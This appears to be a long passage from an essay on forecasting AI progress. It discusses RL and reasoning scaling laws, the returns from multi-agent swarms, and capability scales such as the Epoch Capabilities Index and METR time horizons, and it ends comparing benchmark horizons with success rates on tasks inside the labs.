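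Small errors in measuring per-step accuracy also become large errors in predicting success on long tasks. If measured accuracy is 99% per step but the true figure could be half a percentage point higher or lower, success on 100 steps could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. For 1,000 steps, the range is from less than one in a million to 0.7%. Benchmarks with a few hundred questions are too small to measure accuracy to within half a point, and their separate questions don't capture how the steps in a real project depend on each other.

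The list of parts may also be incomplete. There may be no benchmark for choosing a worthwhile problem, or for noticing that months of work rest on a false assumption. Leaving out such a skill amounts to assuming that the model always gets it right, which makes the forecast too optimistic. But the forecast will be too pessimistic if the model finds a way to avoid the steps it is bad at. Component forecasts should therefore work best for tasks that are longer versions of what models already do, such as a larger programming project, and worst for work that depends on a skill nobody has learned to test.

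## Counting the gains that pretraining loss does not show

Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming, while the loss of most of its base models stayed near 0.90. A forecast based only on the loss curve would have missed this progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes nearly all of it to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

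### How ability rises while loss stays put

In the usual form of RL for language models, the model writes several answers to a problem, often 16, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. This happens after the lab has measured pretraining loss.

If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts produces a right answer in about one group in 600. If a better base model solves it once in 100 attempts, about one group in 7 contains a right answer, and the problem is useful for training roughly 90 times as often. Both models would score near zero on a test that allows one attempt per problem.

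Longer reasoning also raises ability. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing 10,000 tokens of working allows much more computation than answering at once, and lets the model notice mistakes. Pretraining loss does not capture this gain, because the model has to predict each token immediately. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity, and lists this as a weakness of loss as a measure.

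### Kaplan's comparison

In December 2026 Kaplan compared the losses of seven models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. That version adds many benchmarks of Anthropic's own, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports these index scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
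|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

As before, the losses are comparable only within each company. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking by loss would put them in the wrong order. Kaplan used this to argue against limiting AI development by loss alone.

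The table does not separate RL from longer reasoning, because o1 and o3 have both. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, which is reasonable if RL's share includes the reasoning it made possible. Some of the gains had another source, since Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 3 points more than its predecessor before Anthropic introduced its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

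The table also does not show that loss had stopped mattering. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 uses long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. The table lacks the most informative entry, a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's RL training. If a better base makes RL more productive, that model might have beaten o3 by more than 10 points.

### Does a better base make RL more productive?

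Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where a program can check every move and small models are good enough to study. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on puzzles in which a single wrong move meant failure. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL they fitted

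R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, L is its pretraining loss, and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. The function f gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, for a model with N parameters pretrained on T tokens.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. Each tenfold increase in RL compute also produced a larger gain in models pretrained on more tokens. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text.

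So Kaplan's table probably understates the benefit of a lower loss, because it compares base models that received very different amounts of RL. However, each of Shen and colleagues' two experiments used a single pretraining corpus, whereas frontier labs change theirs between model generations.

OpenAI describes the stages after pretraining as eliciting abilities the base model already has. If RL did only that, the base model's success over very many attempts would limit what RL could achieve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured their success in one attempt and within 1,024 attempts. Usually, success in one attempt rose and success within 1,024 fell, so the trained model was more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that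 the 14-billion-parameter base model rarely solved, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

In 12.7% of its answers, the same trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it looks, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time. In chess, RL on hard puzzles sometimes promoted correct moves that had been very improbable, but it also reinforced wrong ones. RL can therefore make a rare success common, which is useful whether or not the ability counts as new.

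### Scaling laws for RL

The most thorough attempt to find a scaling law for RL used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the success rate R as a function of RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, roughly the value for their final recipe, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

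Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers had it answer 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the curve fit because early results were erratic. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it correctly predicted the results for the next 50,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

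The ceiling depends on the model and how it is trained. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Using a larger model also raised it, as did allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, though the longer answers slowed early progress. Some methods that did better with little compute fell behind with more. A fitted ceiling therefore forecasts the limit for one model trained in one way, and is only weak evidence of where RL in general will stop improving.

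Other studies fit different curves. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a power law in the failure rate, which they call test loss (it has nothing to do with pretraining loss):

log(failure rate) = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Here E(N) is a fitted constant for each model size. Larger models learned faster, but k approaches a limit, K_max, and the improvement slowed above 32 billion parameters. A fit to the smaller models predicted how fast the largest would learn. Repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but repeating them 100 times led to overfitting. This makes a shortage of problems less pressing than a shortage of text, at least in mathematics.

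Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports gains that are linear in the logarithm of RL steps. Shen and colleagues also used a straight line, because most of their runs ended long before any ceiling appeared. The straight line and the sigmoid can be nearly indistinguishable in the middle of a run. With B = 0.5 (chosen for illustration), they differ by less than one percentage point of the total gain over a 16-fold range of compute around C_mid. At 100 times C_mid, the sigmoid reaches 91% of the possible gain, while the straight line predicts an impossible 108%.

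Cheng and colleagues tested both forms by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continuing the runs to step 350. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line while the run on mathematics and code bent towards a ceiling, a difference nobody could have predicted from the first 200 steps.

The evidence covers much less ground than the evidence for pretraining laws:

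| Law | Longest test beyond the fitted data | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times the compute | Held-out code |
| Khatri and colleagues | 2 to 2.8 times the compute | Held-out problems of the kind used in training |
| Tan and colleagues | From 32 to 72 billion parameters | Held-out problems of the kind used in training |
| Cheng and colleagues | Nearly 2 times the compute | Mathematics, coding and planning benchmarks |

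RL laws are also narrower, since each RL curve describes success on one kind of problem. Tan and colleagues found steady gains on other mathematics tests, little gain in code or science, and, for the larger models, worse results on logic puzzles. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Most economically important work has no automatic grader, so these laws cover the easiest cases.

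Another complication is that Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, which include the time chips spend waiting, so better software can shift their curve without changing what the model learns. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found power laws for the best model size and training settings at each compute budget, which should make RL easier to plan. It also notes that few studies of the subject exist.

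### Ord's cost argument

Longer reasoning has a scaling pattern of its own. Scores often rise by a similar amount each time the number of tokens grows tenfold, until they approach a maximum. For repeated attempts, it is easy to see where such a pattern could come from. A model that solves a problem with probability p succeeds at least once in N independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

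If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once. If a test has equal numbers of problems with success rates near 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts makes another equal share of the problems likely to be solved. The average score therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This only helps if there is a way to identify correct answers, such as a proof checker.

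In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord compared scaling up reasoning with scaling up RL, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times as much reasoning raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL takes about 10,000 times the compute. In a later chart, which fits this estimate, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold from early o1 training to o3. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the RL compute gives about the same gain as three times the reasoning tokens.

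Scaling up RL still looked inexpensive at first because labs started out spending so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought that xAI had already spent as much on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4, and that other labs were close to doing the same. Using a series of rough conversions, he estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation, which takes about 100 times the pretraining compute.

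Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach must come from longer reasoning, which costs money at every use. If a model costs $1 billion to train and 1 cent per answer (both figures are invented), making its answers 30 times longer adds 29 cents to each, and the extra expense exceeds the cost of training after about 3.4 billion answers. A better-trained model that gave the same quality in short answers would incur its extra training cost only once.

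The 10,000-fold figure is based on little data. As Ord acknowledges, OpenAI's published training curves cover a single benchmark, and the company removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the same criticism, and adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. If it fell tenfold a year (an invented rate), a 30-fold burden would disappear in about 18 months. Users who always want the newest ability would still pay the high price, so Epoch AI's argument is a better reply to the claim that the burden is permanent than to the claim that progress at the frontier is expensive.

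Khatri and colleagues found much faster gains from compute than Ord did, but the two results may be compatible. On a sigmoid, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. With their B of about 2, that is 4 times as much, while Ord's factor of 10,000 would require a B of about 0.3. Their 8-billion-parameter model approached a ceiling of about 61%, however, and no amount of extra compute with the same recipe would have taken it to a score of 80%. Going further requires raising the ceiling with a larger model, longer answers or a better recipe. Ord's slow slope may be an average over several such steps, which would make it more useful for forecasting progress across successive models than within a single run.

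Kaplan's index scores allow another rough check of Ord's view that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model less than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and the score rose by 6.5 points. GPT-4.5, with perhaps ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, whose loss was close to GPT-4's. These scores support Ord's view, though the gap is smaller than he estimates, and the models differed in too many other ways for the ratio of the two gains to mean much.

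RL does not always make answers longer, either. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its answers again and became more accurate. Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that the return on RL improves with pretraining.

Progress did not slow in the months after Ord wrote. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that reasoning models had driven an acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026. This counts against a general slowdown but hardly tests Ord's estimate of the returns to RL, because labs may have spent more on RL and reasoning. OpenAI's base models also began improving again in 2026, whereas Ord had assumed that pretraining had stalled.

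The cost argument is strongest for services that answer billions of ordinary questions. It is weaker for discoveries, because a lab pays for the reasoning behind a new proof once and everyone can use the result afterwards.

### Many agents at once

A lab can also use more compute when running a model by having many copies work together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools to exchange messages. It suggests that this could become a new scaling law, at least up to a point.

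The futurist Ramez Naam argues that the returns from adding agents diminish quickly. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents, and at a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in team size adding a constant or shrinking gain. On this view, more agents solve many problems faster but do much less to make harder problems solvable.

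This matters for forecasts of AI speeding up its own development. Naam cites a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling the research workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. In that model, 1,024 times as many researchers would speed up progress about 14,000-fold. If the speed of progress instead grew as the number of researchers to the power of 0.1, it would only double. However, many of the experiments measure benchmark scores, which flatten near their maximum even if the underlying ability keeps improving. They don't directly measure how much research a team produces.

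Many of the discouraging results also come from dividing a fixed budget among several agents. Google and MIT researchers ran 180 experiments with equal token budgets, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into independent parts, and 39% to 70% worse on planning in Minecraft, where each action changes what is possible next. Teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A Stanford study, covered in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, found that a single agent with the same compute was almost always at least as good as a team, except when the input was badly garbled or the model was weak. Neither study shows what happens when a lab adds agents and compute together,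 as OpenAI did.

Coordination can fail even with enough compute. Researchers at NTT and Harvard had agents identify a flag when each agent could see only part of it. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that 16 agents worked best, because larger groups split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. The best number surely depends on the task and on how the agents communicate.

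A better design can also move the point where returns diminish. The coding company Cursor asked two versions of its agent swarm to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from the manual alone. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the old version got stuck in conflicting edits. The new one, which separates agents that plan from agents that write code, passed every test in all the configurations Cursor tried. A curve fitted to the old swarm's results would have badly underestimated the new one's.

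The Navier–Stokes run shows that a very large team of agents can solve a very hard problem, but not how much the size of the team contributed. OpenAI would have to run the same model with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on comparable problems to find out. Until a lab publishes such results, there is little evidence for forecasts that multiply ability by the number of agents or for forecasts that assume a plateau.

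### Which curve to extrapolate

A forecaster should first fix how many tokens, attempts and agents the model may use on each task, because a score means little without that budget. The right curve then depends on what will change and on the kind of task:

1. **A new base model.** Start from the loss curve, and convert loss into scores using models that had similar RL and similar reasoning budgets. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fair pair for this, while GPT-4.5 and o3 are not.
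2. **More RL on the same base, for tasks a program can mark.** Fit both a sigmoid and a straight line to held-out problems of the kind used in training. The published tests support going two or three times beyond the fitted compute. Past that, report the gap between the two curves as uncertainty.
3. **Tasks unlike those in RL training.** Do not use the RL curve. The trend in scores across released models is a better guide, since it includes whatever transfer between tasks has occurred.
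4. **Tasks with answers that are cheap to check.** Plot success against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and multiply the cost of an attempt by the number needed.
5. **Long tasks in which each step depends on the last.** Use a single agent's results. Add a gain for teamwork only if someone has tested teams of about that size on similar work.

Gains from RL and from longer reasoning overlap, so adding their curves can count the same improvement twice. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and a lab plans to use ten times the RL and ten times the reasoning tokens. Ord's AIME figures suggest that the extra RL would add about 15 points and the extra reasoning about 30, for a score of 85%. If RL helps only by making longer reasoning productive, the score would be closer to 70%. Both estimates should be somewhat lower because scores flatten near the top.

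## Choosing a capability measure that still works above human level

Any claim that AI progress is steady, accelerating or flattening compares the sizes of gains, so it needs a scale on which equal steps stand for equal gains in ability. For example, we can learn little about progress from a 15-point gain on a score of 40% unless a point means the same at 85% as at 40%.

### One ranking, two stories

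Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 80%, 92% and 98% on a test. The score rises by 12 points and then by 6, so the rate of progress seems to halve. But the error rate falls from 20% to 8% to 2%, shrinking 2.5-fold and then fourfold, so progress seems to speed up. Both measures rank the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the test results alone which description of progress is right.

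Statisticians call a scale ordinal if it only ranks things, and interval if equal differences on it mean equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10° to 20° is the same increase as going from 20° to 30°. But 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is arbitrary. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another would require a scale with both equal intervals and a true zero. As a measure of ability, a benchmark percentage is only ordinal. A model that scores zero may still have some of the skill, a model that scores 100% may have much more than the test requires, and the questions may get harder at an uneven rate.

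Elo ratings, which come from chess, do have equal steps in one precise sense. The probability that player A beats player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one and a lead of 200 gives about three to one, whether the players are beginners or the best in the world. Evaluators can rate language models the same way, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They can even treat a test question as an opponent that a model beats by answering correctly.

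But these steps are equal only in how they change the odds of winning. If people prefer one model's code to another's 999 times in 1,000, the preferred code could be only slightly better each time. Elo works well for games because ability in a game is nearly the same thing as the chance of winning, but most work isn't a contest against an opponent.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks, including some that are too easy for new models and some that are too hard for old ones. Its formula is

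score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI fits all three at once to a table of scores with many gaps, since most models have taken only some of the tests. Two models that share no benchmark can still get comparable values of C through other models that overlap with both.

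On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.2, a model that scores 88% has odds of 0.88 to 0.12 of answering correctly, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 2. Dividing by 0.2 puts the model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, so C = 160. Models with C = 150, 155, 160 and 165 would score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The index rises by 5 points each time, but the gains in score shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7. The index therefore removes the slowdown that appears on any single test as models approach the maximum score.

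Epoch AI sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nothing special happens at 100 or at zero, so a percentage increase in the ECI is meaningless. These are some of the models that held the record when they came out, in data that Epoch AI downloaded on September 1, 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
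| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before. The fitted trend sped up by 90% in April 2024. The newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to other models, which gained 6. This ratio of 2.3 is higher than the earlier 1.9 partly because the newer analysis starts with GPT-4 and leaves out the rapid gains of 2022. The first reasoning model came out five months after April 2024, so either the fitted date is imprecise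 or something besides reasoning models contributed to the acceleration.

If the trend line for reasoning models continues, the record should be about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. In the two months after Claude Fable 5, no model in the data beat it, while the trend line rose to 164.5. The record was still inside the interval, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

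The labs' own versions of the index show faster growth. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. METR estimated in November 2026, counting unreleased models, that Anthropic's index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in spring 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace.

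### Time horizons

A time horizon measures difficulty in hours of human work. METR, which introduced the measure in March 2025, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Have the model attempt every task, usually six times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time.
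4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve has the same form as the ECI formula:

success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Log h represents the model's capability, and log t represents the task's difficulty.

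A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

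METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that the horizons of recent models were growing about tenfold a year, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 once RL took up a large share of training compute. The slowdown had not arrived by November 20, 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing coverage of the update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons still double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

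### How the choice of scale changes the story

METR measured a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The table compares that increase with all the progress from GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, to Opus 4.5.

| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 (32 months) | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (under 3 months) |
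|---|---|---|
| Minutes of human work | 289 | 426 |
| Doublings of the horizon | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| ECI points | 23.8 | 5.0 |

One minor version upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier progress since the first computer when measured in minutes, but about a fifth of the progress since GPT-4 when measured in doublings or index points. The second result is more plausible, because the upgrade was fast progress for so short a period but clearly not more than half of all progress in AI.

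The last two rows agree because the two measures are nearly equivalent. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. A chart of the ECI shows a straight line and a chart of horizons in hours shows exponential growth, but the two charts are roughly the same evidence.

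There is a case for each scale. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. But the time people need seems to rise exponentially with a task's difficulty. A student who has to learn the subject first may need a thousand times as long as a mathematician to solve a problem, but few people would call the mathematician a thousand times more able. Studies of how long people take on tests also find that differences in ability multiply that time. On that view, the exponential curve describes how people slow down on hard tasks, and the underlying improvement in AI is closer to linear.

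I don't think we can decide between these views from the data, but a forecaster can at least check whether a conclusion still holds after the change of scale. For example, Opus 4.6 is still more capable than Opus 4.5 on the new scale, but progress is no longer exponential.

Even the size of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If Opus 4.5's figure is exact, the gain could be anything from almost nothing to nearly four doublings.

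### Could new tests have produced the acceleration?

A sceptical essay from 2026 argues that there is no good scale for measuring AI capability. Every existing scale measures something related to capability, but nobody knows how to convert those measurements into capability itself. IQ tests have the same weakness. Their designers choose the units so that scores follow a bell curve, which makes the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 equal by convention, without any evidence that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

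For the ECI, the convention is the S-shaped function σ. The curve can be stretched and shifted for each benchmark, but its basic shape is fixed, so on any one benchmark the step from 50% to 73% equals the step from 88% to 95%. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well, and if each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models. This is a good reason not to read much into the gap between two particular models. It matters less for the broad trend, which would look similar with most reasonable curves.

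A more damaging objection is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers want tests that separate the current ones. In 2024, when reasoning models arrived, designers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where such models are strongest. These newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The index's measure of general capability may therefore have shifted toward what the new models do well, which would bend the trend line upward even if the rate of progress across all kinds of work had not changed.

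METR's horizons also combine two kinds of task. The shortest quarter of the tasks are single software actions that take seconds or minutes, and most of the rest are longer projects made of many such actions. As in the 100-step calculation, a small gain in accuracy per step can produce a large gain in finished projects. This would make the horizon rise faster once models had mastered the short tasks, and its trend does speed up near that point. Mixing the two kinds of task can also lower a model's horizon when it does better on the short ones. If one changes the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

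The best available reply is a set of cross-checks Epoch AI published in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each predicted results up to six months ahead. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was usually two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is still uncertain. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools.

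These checks rule out a quirk of one index, but they are weaker evidence against the essay's argument. The three measures that accelerated all draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and labs have concentrated their RL. WeirdML, which kept the same design throughout, is the closest to a control and shows no break, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

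I think models did start to improve faster at work a program can check. We don't know whether they improved faster at everything else. A set of difficult tasks from many fields, unchanged since before 2024, would settle this better than another index.

### What fails above human level

**Tests stop measuring progress once models approach the maximum score.** When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with a setup adapted to OpenAI's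 models, but 70.3% with the standard one.

When scores are near 100%, the ECI formula needs more precision than ordinary tests provide. On the invented benchmark above, a score of 98% implies a capability of 169.5, and a score of 99.5% implies 176.5. That 7-point gap equals half a year of progress at the current trend, but a test of 50 questions cannot detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points in the score. On a larger test, one faulty question would hide the difference.

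**Nobody has timed people on the longest tasks.** METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them at least 8 hours long, but the suite still had few tasks that the newest models failed. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and 4 of them reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher. Without failures, it is impossible to locate the task length at which a model's success rate falls below 50%. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

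Longer tasks are expensive to time. To get one data point from five experts attempting a six-month project, METR would have to pay for two and a half years of work. The times also become less reliable, because METR averages only the successful attempts. If the slower half of the experts give up, the average covers only the faster half and understates how long the task takes. METR already estimates the times for some tasks instead of measuring them. The November update added much longer tasks with estimated times, so a one-week horizon depends partly on someone's judgment of which tasks take a week.

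A problem that no person has solved has no human completion time. A forecaster could ask experts to estimate how long it would take a person, but a time horizon based on those estimates would measure the experts' guesses as much as the model's ability.

Marking a test requires knowing the right answers, which becomes difficult when a model does better work than the people marking it. Formal proof solves this for part of mathematics. The model writes its argument in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, and the program verifies every step, even if few people could follow it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. A verified proof also doesn't show how hard the problem was, so a count of proved theorems, like a test score, is not an interval scale.

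Contests between models also need no answer key, and they have no ceiling as long as someone can build a stronger opponent. The rules of a game determine who wins, so the scale can extend well past the best human players. Essays, research plans and legal advice need a judge, who will reward length, confidence or style if they can't tell excellent work from brilliant work. Contests are therefore most useful where results are easy to verify.

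METR's November update tried to measure some of the rest. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still have plenty of room to improve on these tasks. But the scores depend on a small group of people, whose judgment limits how much ability the tasks can detect.

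### Benchmarks and work inside the labs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

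Naam used these data, and a similar chart from Google, to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam puts the real 80% success horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

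One can check this roughly by putting METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, at the middle of each range of task lengths:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

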